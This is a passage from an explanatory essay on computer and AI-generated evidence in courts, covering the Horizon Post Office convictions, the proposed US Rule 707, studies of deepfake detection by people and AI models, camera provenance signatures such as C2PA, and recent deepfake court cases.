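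A jury at Guildford Crown Court tried the theft charge in October 2010. The judge told the jurors that there was no direct evidence that the defendant had taken any money. Investigators had found no hidden cash or unexplained spending. The case rested on a gap between the cash in the safe and the figure in Horizon, so if that figure was wrong, there might have been no theft. The judge also asked the jurors whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a "tried and tested" system, in use at thousands of post offices.

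Horizon's accuracy across all branches is weak evidence that a particular shortfall is real. Suppose there are 14,000 branches, and each year the software wrongly shows a large shortfall at 7 of them while managers steal a similar amount at another 7. Horizon is right at 99.95 per cent of branches, but investigators visit only the 14 with large shortfalls, and half of those managers are innocent.

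To rebut the presumption, Misra needed evidence of a fault that could have affected her branch, in West Byfleet. The Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, held the transaction logs, the list of known errors and the records of engineers' work. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of this material and asked the court to stop the case because they hadn't received it, but the judges let it go ahead. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could therefore only suggest ways the system might have failed. A Fujitsu engineer who knew the system from the inside testified for the prosecution that he saw no sign of such failures at her branch. The jurors heard about a bug found at a branch in Falkirk, but the engineer told them it had not affected hers. They convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

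Days before the trial, the Post Office's legal department received a report warning that another bug could affect cases in which managers were disputing Horizon's figures. The bug was in a newer version of the software than the one Misra had used, so the report would not have cleared her by itself, but it would have made Horizon much harder to describe as "tried and tested". In 2013 the Post Office's barrister advised that the Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Nobody told Misra about this advice, and her conviction stood for another eight years.

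Defendants did better when someone with access to the data told the court what had happened to it. In 2014 prosecutors accused two nurses in Wales of inventing patients' blood-sugar readings, because the hospital's database held no matching tests. The nurses faced the same presumption as Misra, but an engineer from the company that made the meters revealed in court that he had deleted records from the database. The judge excluded the computer evidence and the case collapsed.

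### Clearing the convictions

Fujitsu's records of known errors came out only after 555 managers sued the Post Office and a court ordered it to hand them over. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the manager knowing. The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, of which lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took about £46 million. Rebutting the presumption had therefore cost more than £80,000 per claimant, and no single defendant on trial for theft could have found that much money and time.

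In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. By then campaigners had counted more than 900 prosecutions of branch staff based on Horizon, about 700 of them brought by the Post Office, and 236 people had gone to prison. Individual appeals were slow, and some people were too old, ill or distrustful to start one.

Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, without anyone having to apply. It covers theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences that people working in Horizon branches supposedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. Scotland passed its own Act. As with the drug cases in Massachusetts, quashing convictions this way almost certainly cleared some guilty people too. The government accepted this, and required anyone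 claiming compensation to sign a statement that they were innocent. By June 2025 it had paid more than £1 billion to about 7,300 people across all its compensation schemes, most of whom had never been convicted.

The Act left out some people whose cases look similar. It does not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles state benefits. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts these at about 100, brought with the Post Office's support, and the department had still not finished reviewing them in July 2026. The Act also does not cover convictions involving Capture, an accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s. In a House of Lords debate on 10 March 2026, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned on both systems, put these at fewer than 30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims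 and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The first case was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal, although the government had already agreed to compensate Capture users. The convicted woman is dead, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### Hidden records or a bad presumption

Ministers have blamed the Horizon convictions mainly on the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew. The Court of Appeal also based its 2021 decision on failures of investigation and disclosure. On this view, the presumption that the computer worked is sound, because an honest prosecutor would have handed over the error records and the defence could have used them to rebut the presumption.

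But the presumption also made non-disclosure easier. English prosecutors must disclose material that might undermine their case, and a prosecutor who starts from the belief that the computer was right has little reason to look for it. A defendant's request for the error list looks speculative, because she cannot point to a fault that the list would confirm. The two explanations are therefore less opposed than ministers suggest. A dishonest prosecutor could have hidden records under any rule, but under this one the Post Office did not have to say anything about Horizon's reliability until a defendant produced evidence of a fault, and only the Post Office had that evidence.

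In January 2025 the government asked the public whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and whether defendants could rebut it in practice. The call for evidence closed in April 2025. Eleven months later Lord Beamish, supporting an amendment by Lady Chakrabarti to the Victims and Courts Bill, complained that ministers had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. Ministers preferred to leave the presumption alone and act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts manage criminal cases. One peer welcomed the offer but regretted that it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". He also asked for matching changes to the rules for civil courts. Civil cases matter here because the Post Office sued managers as well as prosecuting them. In 2007 a judge held Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, liable for a shortfall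 of about £26,000, and he ended up owing £321,000 in costs.

Baroness Kidron, another supporter of the amendment, called the offer a quick fix. She asked how someone accused because of a software fault could make a case "without having proper access to the system". A rule of procedure could largely meet her objection if it required prosecutors to hand over error records early in every case that depends on software. Merely reminding prosecutors of their existing duties would not have helped Misra.

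### Section 69 again, or different rules for different software

Bringing back section 69 would do less than its supporters hope. It was in force in the 1990s, when courts convicted people on Capture's figures. It applied only to evidence that a party offered at trial, so it would not have covered the many branch managers who pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of escaping a theft charge. And if a store detective could vouch for the tills in *Shephard*, the Post Office would have had no trouble finding someone to vouch for Horizon, as it did at Misra's trial. The government also warns that the old wording might now cover every text message and email, so prosecutors would need a certificate for each one.

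Section 69's one advantage was that the party with the records had to show first that the computer had worked. Anyone who signed a certificate knowing it was false committed an offence, so some Post Office employees might have hesitated to sign that Horizon had been working properly.

The UK government prefers to sort evidence by type. Any reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, automated fraud or plagiarism detection, and reports compiled from hospital staff's handheld devices. The government would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, and its examples are messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports on the contents of a phone. The last two don't fit the distinction well. A breath tester calculates its figure, and a phone-extraction program interprets the phone's databases, so it can attach the wrong time or sender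 to a message. Breath testers still deserve lighter treatment, because they are well tested and run a self-check in front of the driver.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists including Mason and Paul Marshall, a barrister who has represented convicted managers, proposed that the party relying on a system should first disclose its known errors, its audits and how its engineers handle reported faults. If these raised no serious doubt, the court would accept the record. If they did, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record in question. This is better than the government's list because the burden of proof depends on evidence of problems, and a system that nobody has audited is not presumed reliable. It would add work to every case, though, and English courts deal with tens of thousands of drink-drivers a year.

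The expense would be easiest to justify when the accuser runs the computer and its record is the only evidence of an offence. A drink-driver has usually given the police some other reason to stop him, but at West Byfleet the theft appeared only in Horizon's records.

### The American draft on AI

In American federal courts, the party offering a computer record must first give evidence that the machine worked, but the standard is low. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that party describes the process and gives enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it "produces an accurate result". Under another rule, a qualified person's written certificate can replace a live witness. Expert testimony must meet a stricter test, which grew out of the *Daubert* case. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable and properly applied.

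This leaves a gap when a program gives the kind of opinion an expert would give, but no expert testifies. Say a police officer runs Agnes's gate video through face-recognition software, gets Ralph's name and tells the jury. The officer doesn't know how the program works, and because he offers no expert opinion of his own, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies to him. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026), that no rule directly stops a victim or officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

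The officer's evidence could be much weaker than it sounds, and an expert would know to say so. If the program wrongly matches one face in a million, and he searched ten million driving-licence photographs, he should expect about ten false matches. Even if the culprit's picture was in the collection and the program found it, Ralph would be one of about eleven matches, with a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit.

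The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Under the draft, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, the output would have to meet Rule 702's standards whenever that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Justice Department dissented because it thought that Rule 702 already covered AI output and that the draft dealt with a problem nobody yet had.

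The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some people told it to wait because they saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from bypassing the safeguards on human experts (ACTL, *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

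Most commenters agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, objected that the term, read literally, covered any computer printout, and a columnist at Above the Law asked about calculators and spreadsheets. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Roth correctly answered that "the status quo already allows this", but a rule that spelled out how to do it might still have made the practice more respectable.

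In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to meet these objections. The new version has five main features:

- It applies to "artificial intelligence", which it defines, in words from a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.
- The output must help the jury, rest on sufficient data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of them to the case.
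- The party offering it must ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system produced it, and can rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.
- That party must give the other side reasonable notice.
- Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof are exempt.

The notes add that judges should usually reject output from a system whose workings nobody can explain. A party can overcome this objection with an expert who describes how the developers trained the system, and with studies that show a low error rate. This is sensible, because test results are a better guide to a program's reliability than an explanation of how it works. Courts learned that from bite-mark evidence, where dentists could explain how they reached their conclusions but had not shown that their methods were accurate.

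Changing "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" fixed the problem with calculators, but it also moved the rule further from covering cases like Misra's. Horizon added up stamps, pensions and cash, sometimes wrongly, but it made no predictions, so an American prosecutor with a system like it would probably still need only Rule 901(b)(9) and a certificate. According to the redraft's notes, meeting Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough for AI output. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts that the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has gone further and called for abolishing that rule. Abolition alone would leave ordinary accounting software with no rule of its own, so a stronger rule would have to replace it.

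The committee held off sending the redraft out for comment so that it could first ask technology experts, at its autumn meeting, whether any rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. It produced no rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a project stuck in arguments over how to define AI and how much to ask of litigators, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it.

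| Rule | Who has to go first | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, England, until 2000 | The party offering the record | The computer was working properly and misuse had not made the record inaccurate |
| English presumption, since 2000 | The party contesting it | The software may have been faulty, after which the other side must prove that it worked |
| US Rule 901(b)(9) | The party offering the record | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that the process is accurate |
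| US draft Rule 707, May 2026 | The party offering the AI output | Reliability is more likely than not, ordinarily through an expert |

Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to cover a witness repeating an AI system's output, as it already covers a witness repeating another person's statement. The officer could not then simply report the match in court. One advantage is that every trial judge already knows the hearsay rule. Bellin also considers its dozens of exceptions surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad, but some of them look risky for software. The exception for routine business records, for example, exists because firms depend on their own books and so have reason to keep them accurate. The Post Office depended on Horizon for its books, yet Horizon's records were unreliable.

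### Questioning a program

The committee doubts that hearsay rules fit AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Agnes's lawyer can press Ralph for details and check them, but a face-matching program has no memory of other details to ask about. It also can't swear an oath or be prosecuted for perjury. Questioning the officer doesn't help either, because he only pressed a button.

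A lawyer could question a chatbot and get fluent answers, but if she asked why it picked Ralph, its explanation would be newly generated text that might have little to do with how it produced the name. The chatbot might also change its answer because she phrased the question as a challenge. Zajac and Hayne's young witnesses changed their answers when challenged too, but a court could at least ask them what they had seen.

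A better substitute for questions is to run the program again, since a program can be tested thousands of times and a witness can't. Ralph's expert could feed in the same video with the brightness changed, or videos of people whose identity is known, and count the mistakes. She could also run the identical file twenty times. If the program named Ralph on twelve runs and somebody else on eight, the jury should hear about the eight. The committee suggests that an opponent might also use a system's earlier inconsistent outputs to challenge it, much as lawyers use a witness's earlier statements. The committee is still concerned about the lack of cross-examination, and advises judges to consider warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

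All of this depends on access. Ralph's expert would need the version of the program that the police used, which the developer may have since updated, along with its settings, the original video and the search log. She would also need the developer's own tests and its list of known faults. Some software licences forbid outside testing, so she would need permission too, and the draft's notes include the question of whether independent evaluators and the other side can get research licences on reasonable terms. She would need enough notice to do the work before the trial, and Ralph would need the money to pay her.

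Developers often object that their code is a trade secret. Judges can deal with much of this objection by ordering an expert to inspect the code in confidence, as they already do in disputes between companies. Even then, reading millions of lines could take months and might not reveal a fault that depends on two branches' terminals losing their connection at the wrong moment. For a system like Horizon, the engineers' own list of errors is easier to hand over and quicker to read, and it was what Misra's expert most needed. A trained AI system's faults are not written down anywhere in its code, so the nearest equivalent is a record, which someone independent must have kept, of how often the system has been wrong on cases like Ralph's.

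## Checking a recording: detectors, signatures made at capture, and custody

Researchers have begun to measure how often people and programs misjudge synthetic recordings, and most results from 2025 and 2026 show poor accuracy. A signature made inside the camera avoids this guesswork, but few people have a camera that makes one. Everyone else has to rely on where the file has been and on evidence outside the file.

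### People and general AI models

For *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 real photographs of the sort that turn up in small civil disputes. There were 20 for each of ten subjects, including dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph in detail, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, giving 1,200 synthetic images. Then 136 adults without forensic training judged 20 pictures each, half of them real.

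People were right 64.8 per cent of the time when they gave a verdict. They missed just over a third of the fakes and rejected just over a third of the real photographs. Detection depended heavily on the generator, with people catching 93 per cent of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. For the Gemini images, a verdict of "synthetic" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, little better than judging a witness by his face. People also rejected 51 per cent of the real receipts, often because of the creases and warping that real till receipts have.

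The four AI models in the study (GPT-5.1, two versions of Gemini 3 and Qwen3-VL) made the opposite mistake. None of them called any of the 200 real photographs synthetic, but on average they caught only 44 per cent of the fakes, and 6 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Asking several models hardly helped, because they often missed the same images. All four missed the same 39 per cent of the fakes, compared with about 10 per cent if models with those scores had made independent errors. People made different mistakes. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it. Still, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15 per cent of the images.

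The participants saw no testimony, custody records or other exhibits, so the study is a better guide to decisions at a shop's refund desk than to a jury's. Nearly all the written reasons were in Chinese, and people elsewhere may do better or worse. The real photographs came from public collections and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models' perfect score on real images less impressive.

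Video is at least as hard to judge. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of one person speaking, as in an interview or an official statement. People correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real clips but only 52.6 per cent of the synthetic ones, and the best detection programs did little better than chance. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people were shown 36 clips and were right 60 per cent of the time, but they caught only 43 per cent of the clips that a generator had made from a written description alone.

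Voices may be worse still. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was an AI clone of the speaker in the other, the typical listener answered "same person" 83 per cent of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 per cent. Courts often let someone who knows a voice identify it on a recording. A close relative might do better than these listeners, but recognising the voice no longer shows that the person spoke the words.

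### Why detection software falls behind

A trained detector learns from thousands of images labelled real or synthetic. It picks up small regularities, invisible to people, that generators leave in an image's fine texture. Newer generators leave different traces, so the detector's score drops. In tests reported in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free scored 98.9 per cent on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, but 60.2 per cent on images from GPT-Image-1.5 and 72.1 per cent on those from GPT-Image-2.

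Compression removes the traces too. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, and *DailyBench* (2026) suggests that many detectors depend on that detail. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG lowers the performance of trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. A forger can do this in a few seconds. Social networks and messaging apps also compress pictures routinely, so an honest person does it without noticing by sending a photograph to a friend.

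*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about disputed photographs. It tested detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims about public events, and on 638 real photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten detectors that judge only the image caught 28 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the real photographs. The detector that had done best on eight older tests averaged 95 per cent accuracy on those but 61 per cent on this one, giving equal weight to fakes and photographs.

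General-purpose AI models did better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the real photographs. Some of its success came from reading captions and watermarks. When the researchers cropped these out, as a forger would, the general models' detection rate on the affected images fell by about 13 percentage points.

Small edits were the hardest to catch. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. The collection includes only fakes that someone exposed and documented, not those that fooled everyone, so the real catch rates may be lower.

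A flag from a good detector is much stronger evidence than a pass. Gemini 3.8 Flash flags 60 per cent of fakes and 1.57 per cent of genuine pictures, so a flag gives a likelihood ratio of about 38 in favour of the picture being fake. A pass gives a ratio of only about 2.5 in favour of its being genuine, because 40 per cent of fakes also pass.

Requiring two detectors to agree makes a flag stronger still. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, compares this with Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for any crucial fact. Ali ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 images from GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 real photographs:

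| When to call a picture synthetic | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detector flags it | 95.7 per cent | 20.7 per cent | 4.6 |
| At least two flag it | 69.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 42 |
| All three flag it | 6.5 per cent | None of 2,000 | Very high, but few fakes caught |

A court that fears accusing an honest witness should prefer the second rule to the first. The real photographs in this test were from 2014 or earlier, however, so the detectors may partly have been distinguishing old cameras from new software. Pictures from modern phones, which process images heavily, might produce more false alarms.

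### How a camera signs a picture

A provenance record lets people check a recording by calculation instead of relying on a detector's guess. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose Agnes photographs her broken gate with a camera that follows this standard.

1. The camera holds a secret number called a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check its signatures, and a certificate connects that public key to the camera's maker.
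2. When Agnes presses the shutter, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the protected part of the file. It stores the hash in a manifest, a block of data about how the picture was made, and signs the manifest with the private key.
3. If Agnes crops the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program records the crop, calculates a new hash and adds its own signature.
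4. Ralph's lawyer opens the file in a checking program. The program recalculates the hash, tests the signatures with the public keys, and looks for the signers' certificates on a public list of trusted ones.

Forgers used to move genuine wax seals from one letter to another. A camera's digital signature does not work on another file, because the camera calculates it from one particular picture. But *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows only which key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since, so the statements in the record could still be false.

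Support for the standard is growing but patchy. Google has built it into its Pixel phones. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still pictures but not video, and *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* (Stout) reports that individual photographers can now buy a licence to share this proof. OpenAI and TikTok also use the standard, according to *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). Generators can use it to label a picture as synthetic, so the same kind of record may support a genuine photograph or expose a fake.

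### How signatures fail

The most common failure is that the record disappears. X removes it from every uploaded picture, so none of the AI images Ali collected there still had one. Changing the file format or compressing the file again also breaks the match with the hash, even if the picture looks the same. A missing record is therefore not enough to tell whether a picture is genuine.

A watermark hidden in the pixels can survive when the attached record is lost. Ali checked 200 of the images for SynthID, a watermark that OpenAI had started adding to its pictures. It appeared in 36 of the 55 posted on or after 25 April 2026, in none of those posted earlier, and in none of 200 real photographs. A watermark is therefore good evidence that an image is synthetic, but a forger can use a generator that does not add one or, as Tan and colleagues note, remove it by repainting the image slightly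 with another model.

A forger can also photograph a screen playing a fake video. The signature is valid because the camera did take the picture. Sony checks for depth to confirm that the subject was a real object and not a flat display. This stops the simplest version of the trick, but nothing in a camera can detect that a scene was staged with actors.

The third problem is that someone may misuse a key without stealing it. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking program still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the standard, which does not require programs to check for revoked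 certificates.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found weaknesses that matter in a lawsuit. They replaced the time stamp on a signed picture and changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and the checking programs they used showed the false details without a warning. A signed image from Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. They are right that a tick on a screen should not be accepted as proof, but a signature is still useful evidence if an expert has checked the certificate and the date comes from another source.

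Apple built a separate system, Reference Image, for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes the weakness this system addresses. A program that signs pictures has no way to check whether the pixels it receives came from the camera. With Reference Image, the sensor makes its own key in the factory and signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system handles them. If the photographer wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check that signature, convert the raw data into an image and sign the result.

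The phone also collects signed time stamps from Apple before and after the photograph. Apple (2026) says these guarantee that the photograph was taken between the two times. This would have helped Agnes. If the later stamp on a picture of Ralph with the mare were from the night the mare disappeared, nobody could have made the picture after the dispute began. Apple can cancel a single fraudulent picture or every picture from one sensor. But photographers have to turn the feature on, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens.

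### An unsigned recording that passes the detector

If signatures become common, unsigned recordings will be weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 recordings are in dispute and 100 of them are synthetic. A detector catches 80 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine recordings, roughly matching the most accurate of Ali's three open-source detectors. Suppose also that no forger gets a fake signed.

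| | No genuine recording is signed | 90 per cent of genuine recordings are signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned genuine recordings | 900 | 90 |
| Unsigned fakes | 100 | 100 |
| Unsigned genuine recordings that pass | 855 | 85.5 on average |
| Unsigned fakes that pass | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that an unsigned recording that passes is genuine | 98 per cent | 81 per cent |

Agnes's unsigned gate video is the same file in both columns, and the detector is equally good. The chance that the video is fake rises from about one in 44 to about one in five because most other honest people now sign their recordings. With a detector as weak as B-Free was on Yu and colleagues' images, that chance would rise from 7 to 42 per cent. People whose genuine recordings the detector wrongly flags are worse off. With no signatures, 36 per cent of flagged recordings are genuine, but once most honest people sign, only 5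 per cent of flagged unsigned recordings are.

By comparison, more than 99 per cent of signed recordings would be genuine, even if forgers got signatures on five of their 100 fakes by filming a screen. A court could reasonably treat signed and unsigned recordings differently, but most people with unsigned recordings would not have chosen to go without a signature. Agnes may have an old phone or a cheap gate camera. Her neighbour may have sent her the video through an app that removed the signed record. Anyone relying on Sony's system has no signature for video.

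Anonymous witnesses may send unsigned recordings for a different reason. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner may fear that a signature will lead back to the phone, and may strip every record from the file before sending it to a reporter. Apple designed its system so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same device, and every finished picture carries the same Apple signature. Gregory, whose organisation WITNESS has worked for years with people who film human rights abuses, gives Apple credit for this. But the design protects only people who can afford the right iPhone, and they may still have to explain how the picture reached the court.

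The fall from 98 to 81 per cent also depends on the court knowing nothing about the camera. If Agnes can show that hers could not sign recordings, the missing signature has no bearing on her honesty, and the figure should go back towards 98 per cent. Her word is not enough, because forgers will also claim to have old cameras. Producing the camera, with other recordings still on it, would be a good start.

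### Where the file has been, and what else recorded the event

For most recordings the best check is still custody. The police should take the video from Agnes's camera or her online account, since a copy that has passed through several phones has lost data and could have been altered on the way. They calculate a hash when they copy the video, and they keep the original. If the file at trial has the same hash, nobody has changed it since. The hash doesn't show whether the video was altered before the police copied it, so if they take three weeks to collect it, someone could have made a fake in that time.

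Some groups now record these steps as they happen. Starling's *Image authentication* presents a prototype archive in which a viewer can click on a photograph to see who captured, stored and verified it, and how. This helps a news organisation or a human rights group that plans ahead, but it would not have helped Agnes, who did not know that anyone would steal her mare.

Agnes may also be able to get a record that she didn't make, because many cameras upload each clip to the maker's server, which logs when it arrived. Suppose the log shows that a clip of the same length arrived from her camera at eleven minutes past two that night. Suppose also, with invented but plausible figures, that the chance of such an entry is 95 per cent if her video is genuine and 1 per cent if somebody made it later. The ratio of these chances is 95, which raises the probability that the video is genuine from 81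 per cent to 99.8 per cent. The ratio for the detector's pass was only 4.75, a twentieth as large. Agnes would have to ask the company for the log, which it may no longer have.

Location data is useful when it comes from outside the file. The GPS position inside a picture may be easy to change, but a phone company's records may show that Ralph's phone was near the pasture, though not who was carrying it. Independent footage from the doorbell camera across the lane is better evidence, especially if its owner handed it over before seeing Agnes's footage. Investigators can also compare the shadows, weather and state of the road with other records from that night.

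Yu and colleagues used this kind of evidence, not detectors, to decide which of their images were fake. They looked for the original photograph, an admission by the person who made the image, a visible mark from a generator or a published investigation. One of the AI models they tested similarly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire partly because the sign had survived the fire. Another model accepted the picture because the light and the hills looked right.

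Outside evidence has gaps too. Companies delete logs, often within weeks, and a person without a lawyer may not know to ask for them in time. There may be no other footage of the soldiers' prisoner, and the witness who filmed the beating cannot hand over the phone without giving up anonymity. A reporter can still match the buildings in the video to a street and look for the prisoner's hospital records. If both fit the video, the case depends less on whether anyone believes the video alone.

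## Disputed recordings in court: who must prove what

American federal judges rarely hear claims that a recording is a deepfake. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked about 2,100 trial and bankruptcy judges whether anyone had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that 15 of the 931 judges who answered said yes. In 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28.

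Some of these disputes had little to do with deepfakes. Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to trace their cases. One dispute concerned a zoomed-in clip from a video that the court had already admitted. In another, a party alleged manipulation but delivered its expert report too late, so the ruling gives little guidance. In a third, the researchers found no sign of the dispute in the court file.

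In the fourth and much more serious case, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person in Texas. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The facts came out in open court only in January 2026, at the sentencing of the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Brinsa points out that nobody has established whether AI made the evidence, and that there is no sign in the public record that a forensic examination exposed it as false.

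The researchers asked about challenges, so their count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and fakes that frightened a party into settling or pleading guilty. They surveyed only federal judges, but state courts hear most American disputes over divorce, rent and ordinary crime, where the evidence is often a file on somebody's phone and many people have no lawyer. The count could also be too high for federal courts if judges who had encountered a deepfake claim were more likely to respond.

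### A fake witness in California, a disputed video in Iowa

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video in which a woman seemed to testify for them. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman had a flat voice and a blurred face, and kept twitching and repeating the same expressions. In September 2025 the judge concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the whole case. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had only suspected the use of AI and had not proved it, but she refused.

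She caught the fake because it was a poor one. People in the 2026 tests caught only about half of the synthetic clips they watched, so a judge cannot count on catching the next one. Dismissal is a heavy penalty for a party with a good case, but it does little to deter someone who would have lost without the fake.

The Iowa Supreme Court dealt with the opposite claim in *State v. Amyda*, decided on 9 October 2026. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant. The police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history.

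The defendant asked the trial judge to exclude the video because nobody could testify to having seen the abuse or explain how the recording came to exist. He also objected that the video was a copy, which Iowa's rules don't treat as equal to the original if there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. His lawyer argued that there was such a question because AI can now produce convincing fakes. The judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted the defendant.

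The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a video, and that the woman's detailed identification of the room, the clothes and the hand was enough. On the second point, the lawyer had described well-publicised deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

Neither of the usual rules for photographs fits this case well. A witness who vouches for a picture has normally seen the scene, but this witness was asleep. The silent witness rule normally requires proof of a reliable recording process, and nobody knew what device had made the video. The court relied instead on details in the video that matched the woman's life. This is the weakest form of authentication against a forger, since someone who knew her and had pictures of her bedroom could now put the same details into a fake. The video already existed when the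 appeal began in 2024, and forging it would have been harder then than with the best generators of 2026. Judges should therefore be careful about applying the court's reasoning to a video that first appears in 2027.

A third case from 2026 shows that a synthetic video can cause trouble even when everyone knows it is synthetic. Brown reports that an Arizona appeal court vacated a manslaughter sentence in *State v. Horcasitas* because the judge had relied on an AI-generated depiction of the dead victim. The problem was the weight the judge gave to an appearance and a voice that the victim never recorded, rather than authentication.

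### The low bar and the draft rule

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), which Iowa's rule resembles, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party says it is. If Agnes swears that a video came from her gate camera, and nothing makes her claim absurd, the jury sees the video and decides whether it is genuine, even if the judge thinks it is probably fake. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and public records bearing an official seal, need no witness to authenticate them.

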